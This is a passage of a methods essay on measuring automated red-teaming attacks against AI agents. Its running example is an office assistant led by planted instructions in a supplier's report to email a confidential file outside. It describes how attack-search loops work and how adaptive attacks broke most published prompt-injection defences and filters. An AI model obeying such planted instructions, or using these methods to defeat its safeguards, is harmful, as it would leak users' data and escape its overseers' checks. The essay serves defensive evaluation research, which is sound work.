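# Keeping test results out of the attacker: held-out evaluation of automated attacks on AI systems

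## Attack search, held-out tests and what can leak

Automated red teaming uses a program, usually a language model, to search for inputs that make an AI system misbehave. Security researchers use it to compare attacks and to measure how much a defence helps, and they mostly report the result as a success rate. A held-out evaluation computes that rate on cases the search has not used, because a rate computed on cases it has used is a poor guide to new ones. This is long-standing practice in machine learning, but it is harder to follow in attack search. The search uses the result of each attempt to choose the next, and results from held-out cases are as useful for this as any others.

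Much current work concerns agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or file storage on a user's behalf. Their typical weakness is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that the agent will later retrieve. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that this weakness arises because current models do not perfectly distinguish instructions, which they should trust, from data, which they should not.

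Suppose an AI office assistant has access to a company's shared drive and mailbox, and a user asks it to summarise a supplier's report. Someone outside the company has planted instructions in the report for the assistant to email a confidential file to an outside address. The terms below all refer to this example.

### The search loop

The *victim* is the AI system under attack, together with its defence, tools and settings. In this example, it comprises the assistant, its access to the drive and mailbox, and any filter that screens retrieved text. A *case* is one evaluation item, consisting of a user task (summarise the report), an attack goal (get the file sent out) and the setting in which the victim runs (this drive and mailbox). *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) first released in January 2025, uses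 much the same unit, pairing a legitimate user task with a malicious injection task.

The *attack generator* is the program that writes the attack for a given case. In the example, the attack is the text hidden in the supplier's report. The victim then starts the user's task and opens the report. The *trajectory* is the log of what the victim did, including its messages, tool calls and any visible reasoning. A judge (a person, a simple rule or another model) decides whether the file was sent, and this decision is the *outcome label*. The search passes the label back to the generator, often with a finer-grained score or part of the trajectory, and the generator writes a new version of the attack. The loop stops when an attack works or the budget runs out.

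Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, ran a loop of this kind with a method called TAP. One model proposed attacks, the target agent ran on them, and an evaluator model scored each attempt from 1 to 10. The proposing model then received the score, the agent's full response and any tool calls the agent made. For the final figures, they replaced the evaluator model with code that inspects the simulated environment, for instance to check whether an email was sent.

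The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of cases on which the attack succeeded, given a stated number of attempts. The number must be stated because it affects the rate. When CAISI tried each of five injection tasks 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, with no change to the attacks or the agent.

### Why practice scores run high

Suppose the search has worked through fifty documents and its best attack succeeds on forty of them. The 80% success rate is correct for those fifty documents but probably too high as a forecast for the next one. The attack may depend on something peculiar to the documents used in the search, such as a file name or a particular kind of user request. The assistant also does not respond identically every time, so a search that keeps the best-scoring version will tend to keep one that scored well partly by luck.

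A little notation makes the second point exact. Let $y(x,c)$ equal 1 if attack $x$ succeeds on case $c$ and 0 if it fails. The attacker would like to maximise the true rate over the cases that will actually come up, but can only compute an average over $N$ practice cases:

$$S(x)=\mathbb{E}_{c}\,[\,y(x,c)\,],\qquad \hat S(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y(x,c_i).$$

Shi and colleagues set up the attacker's problem in this way, with made-up private data and user conversations standing in for the real ones, which the attacker cannot see. If the attack is fixed before anyone looks at the practice cases, and those cases resemble the real ones, $\hat S(x)$ is right on average. A search does the opposite and picks $\hat x$, the attack with the highest practice score. For any fixed pool of candidates,

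$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,\hat S(\hat x)\,]\;\ge\;\max_x S(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,S(\hat x)\,].$$

On average, the winning attack's practice score is therefore at least as high as the best attack's true success rate, and the winner's own true rate cannot exceed the best attack's true rate. For this reason, Shi and colleagues use success on unseen data as the final measure of an attack, whatever score guided the search.

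The evidence is mixed on how far the score falls on new cases. Hofer and colleagues optimised reusable attacks on 18 task pairs from three simulated environments (office work, banking and team chat) and kept a fourth, travel booking, out of training. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, success on the travel tasks fell very little for the TAP attacks and more for attacks from a gradient-based method. Against GPT-5, TAP's success rate held up or improved on new task combinations within the three training environments, but dropped to 0% on travel. That drop was small in percentage points because the same attacks averaged only 4.7% against GPT-5 overall. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026), which concerns malicious add-on skills for coding agents, found no significant drop, and success on held-out prompts matched or sometimes exceeded success on the training prompts.

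So practice scores do not always mislead, but a reader cannot tell from a practice score alone whether it does, so a held-out result is much more useful. CAISI, working with the UK AI Security Institute, developed attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and then ran them on user tasks outside that subset. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. If the red team had practised on the same tasks that produced the 81%, a reader could have attributed much of that figure to practice.

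### Three kinds of case, and one test that stays frozen

Evaluators divide their cases into *training cases* for learning attacks, *validation cases* for choosing among them, and *test cases* for reporting the final figure. In the office example, a team might let the generator practise on 300 documents, compare three finished versions of the attack on another 50, and run the best version on a final 50 that the team has not yet used.

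The team needs a separate validation set because choosing an attack also uses results. The team keeps the version that did best on the 50 validation documents. Although the generator hasn't seen these documents, the team has used them to make its choice, so the inequality above applies to that score too, and the team cannot report it as the attack's success on new documents. The size of the bias depends on how many attacks the team compared.

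In a *frozen test*, nothing the attacker has learned may change once the first test case runs. The generator can still write a different text for each document, using whatever it is allowed to know about that document beforehand, but it cannot learn from results during the test.

Splitting the cases does not by itself determine the *held-out unit*, which is the kind of thing kept unseen until the test, such as a tool, an attack goal, a defence or a victim model. An attack that works on new supplier reports may still fail when the goal changes from sending a file to deleting one, or when the assistant runs on a different model. In the GPT-5 result above, the attack generalised to held-out task combinations but not when the whole environment was held out.

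SAVOR, a recent system described in *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (Hou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), follows this design closely enough to serve as the running example. It does all its learning before testing. A language model reviews successful and failed attacks on training cases and writes three candidate versions of guidance for each type of situation. Validation runs are used to choose which version enters a memory, which is then frozen. For each test case, the generator consults the memory and writes a single attack, the victim runs once, and nothing from that run goes back to the attacker. Agent Security Bench, an existing benchmark, is split into 1,600 training, 200 validation and 200 test cases, with no attacker tool in more than one set. OpenClaw-IPI, which the team built, is split into 480, 60 and 60, with no attack goal in more than one set. SAVOR had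 the highest average ASR in all six pairings of benchmark and victim model, but every figure comes from a single run, and Hou and colleagues advise treating the narrowest margins as ties.

### What counts as a leak

Some real attackers can see how their attacks turn out and try again, and an evaluation that measures them can properly let the attacker use test results. An *online attacker* may see the victim's response to a test case and try again on that case. For example, it plants a text in the supplier's report, sees the assistant ignore it, and plants another. A *streaming attacker* learns from each finished test case before it attacks the next, so a failure on Monday's report informs the text it plants in Tuesday's. Two of the methods that Hou and colleagues compare with SAVOR are online, with five victim runs per test case. The evaluator must say which attacker the score describes.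 This is part of the threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines as the assumptions about an adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

*Outcome leakage* is therefore relative to that statement. It is any path by which results from evaluation cases influence the attacks scored on them, beyond what the stated attacker could know. There are three routes:

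- What the generator reads: the assistant's log from a failed run on a test document ends up in the prompt from which the generator writes a new attack on that same document.
- What the generator's memory keeps: the program saves a note after test document 12, and the note shapes the attack on document 13 in a test that the team describes as frozen.
- Which attack the team reports: five finished attacks run on the test documents, and the team publishes the best score as if the other four had never run.

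Test results can leak by the third route even when the software has no faults and all five attacks were properly frozen, because the leak happens afterwards in a spreadsheet.

Related leakage is common in the field. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 peer-reviewed security and software engineering papers that rely on language models, and judged that 47 had full, partial or likely data leakage. Only ten of the 47 discussed it. Evertz and colleagues rated 27 as "likely", often because the test data had been public before the model's training ended, so the count is partly an inference from dates. They also leaked test data on purpose in a task where models look for vulnerable code. Including 20% of the test data in fine-tuning raised the F1 score, a measure of detection accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the increase grew almost linearly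 with the amount leaked. Fine-tuning on test examples differs from an attack generator reading outcome labels, so there is no reason to expect increases of the same size in attack search, though I would expect leakage to raise scores there too.

### What leakage does to a comparison

Most published claims about attacks and defences concern a *robustness gap*, the difference in ASR between two conditions, such as two attacks, two defences or two victims. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat each ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability and argue that a gap is informative only if the two probabilities are worth comparing and both estimates are valid. Leakage in only one condition violates this requirement, because that condition's ASR then estimates success on partly familiar cases, while the other estimates success on new ones.

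Some invented numbers show the effect. Let $p$ be an attack's success rate without leakage, $\lambda$ the share of test cases whose results leak, and $r$ the share of failures on those cases that the leaked results turn into successes. The measured rate is

$$m = p + \lambda r\,(1-p).$$

Suppose there are 100 test documents, results leak from 20 of them, and the leak turns half of the failed attacks on those 20 into successes. In the table, the comparison of attacks assumes that leakage affects only attack A, and the comparison of defences assumes that it affects only the test of defence X.

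| Measured quantity | No leakage | Leakage on one side |
|---|---|---|
| ASR of attack A | 50% | 55% |
| ASR of attack B | 45% | 45% |
| Lead of A over B | 5 points | 10 points |
| ASR against defence X | 40% | 46% |
| ASR against defence Y | 43% | 43% |
| Defence that looks stronger | X, by 3 points | Y, by 3 points |

Attack A's measured lead doubles, although A is no better at attacking new documents. The ranking of the defences also reverses, which is worse because a company choosing between them would now install the weaker one. This could happen simply because a memory setting was left on during the test of X and switched off for Y. The ranking reverses whenever $\lambda r$ exceeds the true gap between the defences divided by the failure rate against X. In the example, that threshold is 3/60, or 5%, and the leak is 10%.

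Equal leakage does less damage. If $\lambda$ and $r$ are the same for both attacks, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $1-\lambda r$, so A's lead shrinks from 5 points to 4.5 but the ranking stays the same. However, equal exposure does not guarantee an equal benefit. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) cites a detector based on tool names whose score fell from 0.898 to 0.640 once training and test no longer shared tasks, while a detector based on tool counts scored 0.777 with shared tasks and 0.788 without (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). These results come from different datasets, so they do not rank the detectors, but they are a reason not to assume that overlap raises every method's score by a similar amount.

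Reported gaps are often small enough for leaked results to matter. SAVOR's lead over the strongest competing method ranges from 2.5 to 11.8 points across its six settings. In two of them, the lead is smaller than the five points that attack A gained in the table from leaked results on a fifth of its cases.

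## Stating which attacker the score describes

What counts as leakage depends on the stated attacker, so an evaluator has to decide before the first test run whether the attacker may learn from the victim during the test. Two security teams that decide this differently could run similar attacks on the same office assistant and publish very different success rates. Both rates can be correct, as long as readers know which attacker each one describes.

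### What each attacker sees, and when

Suppose training has ended and the attacker carries what it learned in a memory $M$. It faces test case $c_i$ and writes $x_{i,k}$, its $k$-th attempt on that case. Let $r_{i,k}$ be whatever comes back from that attempt, which may be only the outcome label or may be the victim's whole response, and let $R_j$ be everything that came back from an earlier case $j$. The frozen, streaming and online attackers differ in what the generator $G$ can use:

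$$\text{Frozen:}\quad x_{i,k}=G_k(M,\,c_i)$$

$$\text{Streaming:}\quad x_{i,k}=G_k(M,\,c_i,\,R_1,\dots,R_{i-1})$$

$$\text{Online:}\quad x_{i,k}=G_k(M,\,c_i,\,r_{i,1},\dots,r_{i,k-1})$$

The subscript on $G$ means that the attacker can plan a different text for each attempt, and $c_i$ includes only the parts of the case that the attacker may see beforehand.

The frozen attacker corresponds to someone who plants instructions in the supplier's report and never finds out what the assistant did with them. Hou and colleagues designed SAVOR's test for this situation, reasoning that attackers usually prepare their material in advance and that an agent may encounter it only once.

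The streaming attacker corresponds to someone who sends planted reports to many companies that use the same assistant, one company after another. When an attack works, the confidential file arrives at the outside address, so the attacker learns of the success without any access to the victim. The attacker learns less from silence, because the assistant may have ignored the text or never opened the report. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) is a clear example of this design. Its scheduler has a fixed library of 30 attacks and up to five attempts on each harmful request. It sets the order of attacks before each request and uses the results to change the order only for later requests. The paper resets what the scheduler has learned whenever the victim or the defence changes. It also runs the test requests in five different orders, because a streaming attacker's score can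 depend on which cases come early.

Someone attempting a jailbreak (getting a model to break its own rules) is normally an online attacker, because they are the user and read every reply. An outsider who plants documents usually isn't an online attacker, unless they have a copy of the assistant and can guess the user's request well enough to rehearse the whole case in private.

Some attackers combine these features. *DARWIN* (2026) built its attacker's pool of strategies without the test prompts and kept the pool fixed throughout the evaluation. During the test, however, the attacker can make 60 queries per prompt and use the target's responses to refine the attack and update its preferences among strategies. The word "frozen" would therefore fit only the strategy pool. If the updated preferences persist from one prompt to the next, the attacker is streaming as well as online.

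### Attempts are a separate choice from feedback

If twenty employees ask the assistant about the planted report, the attacker gets twenty attempts and may learn nothing from any of them. CAISI's repeated trials showed that extra attempts alone can raise the success rate. One policy in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* ranks the 30 attacks by past success on a different set of 50 requests and never changes the ranking. Against GPT-5.2, it succeeded on 36% of test requests with one attempt, 69% with three and 77% with five.

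Comparing a frozen attacker that gets one attempt with an online attacker that gets five therefore mixes the effect of the attacker type with the effect of the number of attempts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) reports a gap of this kind. It covers 945 contests between three attacking and three defending models over 21 scenarios. The defender started every round afresh, while the attacker could see the defender's earlier responses. The ASR was 0–1% in the first round alone and 7.9–16.8% over 15 rounds. The difference is a persistent attacker's total gain, some of which may come simply from having fourteen more tries. The first-round ASR is also a poor estimate for a frozen attacker in SAVOR's sense, because it measures a model's opening move rather than an attack developed beforehand on other cases.

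An evaluator can isolate the value of feedback by giving two attackers the same number of attempts and showing results to only one. The scheduling study does this by giving all its policies the same library and the same limit of five attempts. It found that feedback from earlier requests was particularly valuable when a defence had made the historical ranking outdated.

The evaluator also has to define what counts as one attempt. Hou and colleagues count one victim run as one attempt on both of their benchmarks. But the Agent Security Bench software repeats the planted text in every tool result except the last, while OpenClaw-IPI inserts it only once.

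| Evaluation | What returns to the attacker during the test | Attempts per test case |
|---|---|---|
| SAVOR (Hou and colleagues) | Nothing | 1 |
| Fixed rankings in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* | Nothing | Up to 5 |
| Feedback policies in the same study | Results from earlier cases | Up to 5 |
| Jain and colleagues | The victim's responses on the same case | Up to 15 |
| *DARWIN* | Feedback from the current target | Up to 60 |

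### Why defences look safe when attackers cannot adapt

Many security researchers would object to withholding any feedback from the attacker. Real attackers adapt, and a defence can score well simply because the attacker in the test had no chance to adapt to it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested this on 12 recent defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The defences took four approaches: prompts that reinforce the intended behaviour, training on known attacks, separate models that filter text, and checks that the attacker supposedly does not know about. For each defence, the team chose the attacks it thought most likely to work from four families: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and human competitors. The threat models ranged from full access to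 the victim's internals to access to only its final output.

The evaluation deliberately set no tight limit on the attackers' computing power, because its purpose was to find out whether a defence works rather than how much computing power it takes to break. The reinforcement-learning attacker had 32 sessions of five rounds on each sample, or 160 exchanges with the defended system. The search attack ran on 80 samples from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplace and travel tasks. Against filters, it also received the filter's confidence score.

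The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against two prompting defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but the search still succeeded against it 71% of the time. More than 500 people also competed on 40 challenges for $20,000 in prizes, and they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran. Collectively they beat every challenge. On a selected subset, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans 100%, although the human figure pools all participants. Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences and warn against ranking the defences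 by these numbers.

Carlini and colleagues had made the same argument in 2019 about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system err. They called an evaluation against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". Researchers had tuned the existing attacks against older defences, so an attack might fail on a new defence that was no safer. Carlini is also an author of the later paper, so the two are not independent.

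More recent work on agents supports this. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that most evaluations still use a fixed attack strategy, and that defences typically do worse once the attacker can query the system and refine its attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing newer defences, which monitor an agent's actions, against an attacker that knows the defence's policy and optimises against it. A near-zero success rate for this attacker would be evidence that these defences are meaningfully stronger than the earlier ones. If they fail in the same way, the low success rates in earlier reports were not measuring security.

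### Knowledge of the defence and results from the test

This evidence is very strong against testing a defence only with a fixed list of old attacks. It is weaker against frozen tests, because the adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues compare with fixed ones had more attempts and computing power as well as feedback, and were often designed for the particular defence. In one experiment, the team kept the feedback and varied the attacker's knowledge of how the defence worked. Against MELON, one of the defences with a hidden check, the search attack reached 76% without that knowledge and 95% with full knowledge.

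Carlini and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that adapts to what the defender has done. An attacker can know what the defender has done before a frozen test begins, and can practise against the defence for as long as its training budget allows. The definition does not require the attacker to have results from the cases that produce the final score.

Practising beforehand gave SAVOR an average ASR across three victims that was 23.1 points higher than a fixed attack's on Agent Security Bench and 28.6 points higher on OpenClaw-IPI, though both attackers had one attempt and no feedback during the test. SAVOR also did better when it had practised against the defence used in the test. When Hou and colleagues tested a memory learned under a different prompt-level defence, its ASR on Agent Security Bench was 72.5%, compared with 76.0% for a memory learned under the tested defence. On OpenClaw-IPI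 the figures were 68.3% and 83.3%. That 15-point difference amounts to nine of 60 cases in a single run, so its size is uncertain. It still suggests that a frozen test can understate an attack if the evaluator also hides the defence during training. CAISI's red team likewise found a serious weakness without learning from the user tasks used for its final score.

An evaluator can therefore take the objection seriously and still keep test results away from the attacker. Feedback that the stated attacker would have becomes leakage only if the evaluator presents the score as one-attempt success on unseen cases. Jain and colleagues' 7.9–16.8% is a proper estimate for an attacker who can return 15 times, but a reader would be wrong to take it as the chance that a single planted document works. A company that advertised the 0–1% from the first round would mislead customers whose attackers can keep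 trying.

Carlini and colleagues support this reply as well as the objection. They hold that researchers who attack a defence should stay within the threat model its designers state. If the designers claim that it resists image changes up to a certain size, success with a different kind of change is useful to know about but does not refute the claim. By the same reasoning, 160 tries against an assistant do not refute a claim that covers only one-off planted documents.

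On its own, this rule would let a vendor pass by choosing a weak attacker. Carlini and colleagues therefore also require a security defence's threat model to describe a realistic adversary and to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. For instance, the maker of a public chat product cannot reasonably assume that each attacker will try only once.

Fixed attacks have the advantage of making defences easier to compare. *AgentSecBench* (2026) gives every defence the same tasks and the same attack budget, because a comparison means little if one defence faces a stronger attack than another. It explicitly excludes attackers who adapt over several turns. But the same fixed text can be a hard test for one defence and an easy test for another whose designers trained it on similar texts. Giving the attacker an equal budget to adapt to each defence is usually fairer than using an identical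 attack, although it takes more resources.

The right attacker depends on the claim. Anyone claiming that a defence is secure needs to test it against an online attacker with a large budget, unless the setting rules out repeated tries. A frozen test is needed to support the claim that an attack generalises, because repeated tries on a case would hide a failure to generalise. A team making both claims can run both tests on the same cases if it finishes the frozen test before the online attacker starts.

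### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues give a more formal account of why the attacker has to be part of the claim. In their account, a threat model defines the probability that an ASR estimates. It has three parts: a criterion for success, a distribution of attack goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works, such as its resources and information. Feedback and the number of attempts fall under the conditions. The probability also depends on how the evaluator combines several attempts into one result per case. With the success indicator $y$ from the previous section, the one-attempt and $K$-attempt probabilities are

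$$\alpha_1=\Pr_c\,[\,y(x_1,c)=1\,],\qquad \alpha_K=\Pr_c\,[\,\max_{k\le K}\,y(x_k,c)=1\,].$$

These are different quantities, even for the same attack on the same victim. A larger sample gives a better estimate of each but does not make them comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

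They give two conditions that are together sufficient for comparing attack success rates: *conceptual coherence* (the rates estimate comparable probabilities) and *measurement validity* (the estimates are accurate). Their worked cases show how published comparisons can fail either condition.

Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their jailbreak method and 0.31 for an established one called GCG. Their method drew eight responses under each of 49 text-sampling settings, or 392 responses per request, and a scoring model picked the best. GCG ran 500 optimisation steps but got only one response per request. The 0.89 therefore estimates roughly the chance that at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 0.31 estimates the chance that a single response does. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have scored GCG on 392 of the 500 candidate attacks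 it produced during optimisation.

They also re-ran part of that study with 49 responses under every setting. The one-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 for most settings, except at the highest levels of randomness, while the best-of-49 rate rose as the output became more random. The difference in best-of-49 rates comes largely from repetition, but a researcher who looked only at those figures could conclude that some settings make the model more vulnerable to any given attempt.

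In another case, they sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat with no jailbreak and sampled 50 responses to each. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model, which also allowed about 50 tries, had reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference is only approximate, but the jailbreak probably added little to what repeated sampling achieves alone. Any attack that gets many tries therefore needs a baseline with the same number of tries.

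The last case concerns validity. If a judge recognises a share $t$ of real successes and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of failures, the expected one-attempt ASR is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}]=t\,\alpha_1+f\,(1-\alpha_1).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues consider two systems with the same true rate of 0.5 and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates can still be 0.46 and 0.60, a 14-point difference caused entirely by the judge's errors. This happens, for example, if the judge's true and false positive rates are $t=0.76$ and $f=0.16$ on one system and $t=0.90$ and $f=0.30$ on the other.

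Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Agent Security Bench, SAVOR averaged 80.3% with one victim run per case, while the online methods RedAgent and IterInject averaged 65.0% and 58.5% with five. The extra runs cannot explain SAVOR's lead, since the lower-scoring methods had them. But SAVOR also had a large supply of training runs, and the online methods had none. The results support a claim about these methods under these budgets, but they do not establish that learning beforehand beats learning during the test.

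### Counting victim runs by phase

Hou and colleagues publish a ledger of these budgets. Its unit is one execution of the defended agent on one case. The ledger doesn't count calls to the attacker's own models, since they give the attacker no new information about that agent.

SAVOR's training used 320 attacker tools with five ready-made seed attacks each, for 1,600 victim runs. These runs already existed as stored logs, but the ledger includes them because someone had to produce them and the attacker learned from them. The test paired 40 unseen tools with five user tasks each and ran every pair once, for 200 runs. RedAgent and IterInject had no training phase, and each made five tries on each of the 200 cases, for 1,000 runs per method.

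| Method on Agent Security Bench | Training runs | Test runs behind the reported score | Total in the ledger | Test results return to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack | 0 | 200 | 200 | No |
| SAVOR | 1,600 | 200 | 1,800 | No |
| Four other methods that learn before the test | 2,880 each | 200 each | 3,080 each | No |
| RedAgent and IterInject | 0 | 1,000 each | 1,000 each | Yes |

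The ledger leaves out validation, as Hou and colleagues state. Running SAVOR's three candidate versions of its guidance once on each of the 200 validation cases would add 600 victim runs:

$$\underbrace{320\times 5}_{\text{training}}+\underbrace{3\times 200}_{\text{validation}}+\underbrace{40\times 5}_{\text{test}}=1{,}600+600+200=2{,}400.$$

The 600 is an estimate, because SAVOR can request further validation runs when two strategies conflict, and a candidate that turns out empty would need none. The omission is still substantial, since including these runs raises SAVOR's total by a third, to 2,400. They also informed the attack, so by this count 2,200 runs contributed to the attack and 200 only measured it.

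A single total hides that distinction. RedAgent used fewer runs than SAVOR, 1,000 against 1,800 or 2,400, but it used all of them on the targets themselves. An attacker who gets one chance at each target could not use its procedure. Hou and colleagues make the same point about AgentVigil, one of the four other methods that learn before the test. AgentVigil used 3,080 runs, but that does not mean RedAgent had less information about the test cases.

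The number of test runs can be misleading, because two methods with the same total can have very different access to the test cases. SAVOR and RedAgent each used 1,000 test runs. SAVOR's total includes 800 runs in which Hou and colleagues tested four later versions of its memory on the same 200 cases, to plot how it changes over further rounds of training. None of those results went back to the attacker. RedAgent's first four tries on each case also add up to 800 runs, but each of those results could shape the next try.

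SAVOR's extra 800 runs are harmless only if nobody used them to decide which version to report. Hou and colleagues report the memory after one round for SAVOR and after five rounds for the four other methods that learn beforehand. A ledger cannot show when a team made such a choice, so the team should include a dated record of the choice with the counts.

Each line of a ledger should give the phase, the number of victim runs, and whether the results returned to the attacker or influenced a choice among attacks. A team can then estimate how many runs another design would need. With $N$ training tools, $S$ seed attacks per tool, $B$ candidates, $V$ validation cases and $T$ test cases, a frozen test like SAVOR's needs about $SN+BV+T$ runs. A purely online method with $K$ tries needs $KT$. Enlarging the test set therefore adds fewer runs for a frozen attacker, one per case instead of $K$.

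### A statement to publish with the score

All of this fits in a short statement. If the attacker has several attempts, the statement should give the success rate at more than one limit, because readers may face attackers who make more or fewer attempts. Reporting several limits does not always require more victim runs. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) uses recorded runs to compare jailbreak methods at 5, 10, 20 and 40 queries. For each limit, it takes the attempt on which the method had already stopped or, if the method was still running, the attempt its own scoring rule would have chosen by then. Two separate evaluators then judge the victim's response to that attempt.

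A general template, with the parts to fill in set in italics, could read:

> A *frozen, streaming or online* attacker succeeded on *number* of *number* test cases against *victim and defence*. The attacker knew *facts about the defence and about each case*, and the test cases were new to it in *held-out unit*. During the test, it received *nothing, results from earlier cases, or the victim's responses on the same case*. It had *number* attempts per case, with one attempt defined as *definition*. A case counted as a success if *rule*. The attacker used *number* victim runs in training, *number* in validation and *number* in the test. Results went back to the attacker or guided a choice in *phases*.

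For SAVOR on Agent Security Bench, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the victim and the defence called Delimiter, the completed statement would be:

> A frozen attacker succeeded on 169 of 200 test cases (84.5%, from a single run of the experiment) against DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the Delimiter defence. The attacker had trained against the same victim and defence, and it had access to each case's user task, agent role, attacker tool and attack goal. The attacker tools in the test were new to it. It received no results during the test and had one attempt per case, meaning one victim run with the planted text in every tool result except the last. A case counted as a success if the victim called the attacker's tool. The attacker used 1,600 victim runs in training, an estimated 600 in validation and 200 in the test. Only results from training and validation were returned to the attacker or used to guide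 a choice.

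## Splitting the cases into training, validation and test

Test cases are never new to the attacker in every respect. In SAVOR's test on Agent Security Bench, the attacker tools were new but the kinds of agent under attack were familiar. An evaluator therefore has to decide what to keep unseen, and that choice determines which claims the score can support.

### Why a random split is usually too easy

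The simplest split is random. This works when the cases have little in common, but benchmark builders usually make cases by combining a small number of parts. OpenClaw-IPI, for example, combines 20 user tasks, 30 families of attack goals and five styles of wording into 3,000 cases. If a team split these at random, almost every test case would have a near-copy in training, with the same task and goal but different wording.

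The same thing happens with tools. Suppose a team has 400 attacker tools (tools that the attack tries to make the agent call) with five cases each, and puts a random 1,600 of the 2,000 cases into training. A test case involves an unseen tool only if none of the other four cases with that tool landed in training. The chance of this is

$$\frac{399\cdot 398\cdot 397\cdot 396}{1999\cdot 1998\cdot 1997\cdot 1996}\approx 0.0016.$$

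On average, fewer than one of 200 test cases would involve a tool that the attacker had not practised on. The score could be a good estimate of the attacker's performance on new cases with familiar tools, but it would provide almost no evidence about its performance on new tools.

Detectors can benefit from shared features in a similar way. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, trained two detectors of malicious Android apps on each of two datasets. Both datasets contained the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google's app store, but one had 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores and the other had 1,000 from Google's store. One detector found 96.4% of the malicious apps in the mixed dataset and 84.6% in the Google-only dataset. The other found 88.3% and 73.4%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of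 Google's store, so the detector had partly learned to distinguish the stores. A random split of the mixed dataset cannot reveal this, because the shortcut works equally well in training and test.

A shared attack goal can create the same kind of shortcut. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025), a guide from the AI security company HiddenLayer, advises against using HackAPrompt, a public collection of 602,000 prompts, to evaluate defences. Many of the prompts are meant to make a model print one particular phrase, so a filter that does well on them may only have learned to recognise that phrase.

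The remedy is to split by group. The team assigns each tool, goal or template to one of the three sets, and every case built from it goes into that set.

### The claim each held-out unit supports

| Kept unseen until the test | Claim that a high score supports | Example with the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User tasks | The attack works when the user asks for something new | Practise on summaries, test on translations |
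| Attacker tools | The attack can make the agent call a tool it has not practised with | Practise with email, test with a payment tool |
| Attack goals | The attack can achieve a new aim | Practise sending files out, test deleting them |
| Defences | The attack survives a change of defence | Practise against one filter, test against another |
| Victim models | The attack carries over to another model | Practise on one company's model, test on another's |

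A team that wants to make two of these claims together has to hold out both units, which uses up cases quickly. With 20 tasks and 30 goals there are 600 pairs. If the team holds out four tasks and six goals, 384 pairs remain for training and only 24 have both a new task and a new goal. In the other 192, only the task or only the goal is new. The team can still run these, but it should report them separately.

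Validation cases should differ from the training cases in the same way the test cases do. If a team wants an attack that works on new tools but compares candidates on tools used in training, it will tend to choose the candidate that has learned those tools best.

Shi and colleagues chose a narrow held-out unit to match the threat that concerned them most, a single planted text that works on many users at once. For each scenario, they fixed the type of private data (such as a passport number), the format of the planted text and the function that the attack exploits. They then created 2,000 prompts with the same system instructions and user request, each with a different conversation history and piece of private data. They split these into training, validation and test sets, with 500 for testing. To discourage overfitting, they practised on random batches of training prompts and varied the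 attacker's email address.

A high score in this test means that a planted text works on new users who make the same request, but it is no evidence that the text would work for other requests. For each search method, Shi and colleagues report the highest success rate that any of its planted texts reached on the test set. They liken this to an adversary who can submit only one text and picks the best, but a real adversary would have to pick it without seeing the test results.

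Some studies hold nothing out for their main results. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) trains a small language model to write an attack for each pair of user task and attack goal in AgentDojo. The model gets up to 260 tries on a pair and stops early if the attack works and the agent also completes the user's task. It succeeded on 58.0% of pairs against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best fixed template. This is a reasonable measure of an online attacker who can make many attempts, but it isn't evidence that the attacks generalise, which Chen and colleagues study separately.

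One of Chen and colleagues' side results may partly reflect practice on the scored cases. GPT-5-nano completed 80.4% of user tasks when nobody attacked it and 90.2% under attack. They attribute the increase to their training, which rewards attacks that leave the user's task intact. A search also tends to keep lucky runs, which could have contributed to the increase.

### The two SAVOR splits compared

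Hou and colleagues held out a different unit on each of their benchmarks. On OpenClaw-IPI, they held out families of attack goals. All cases in a family share the same goal and the same rule for judging success.

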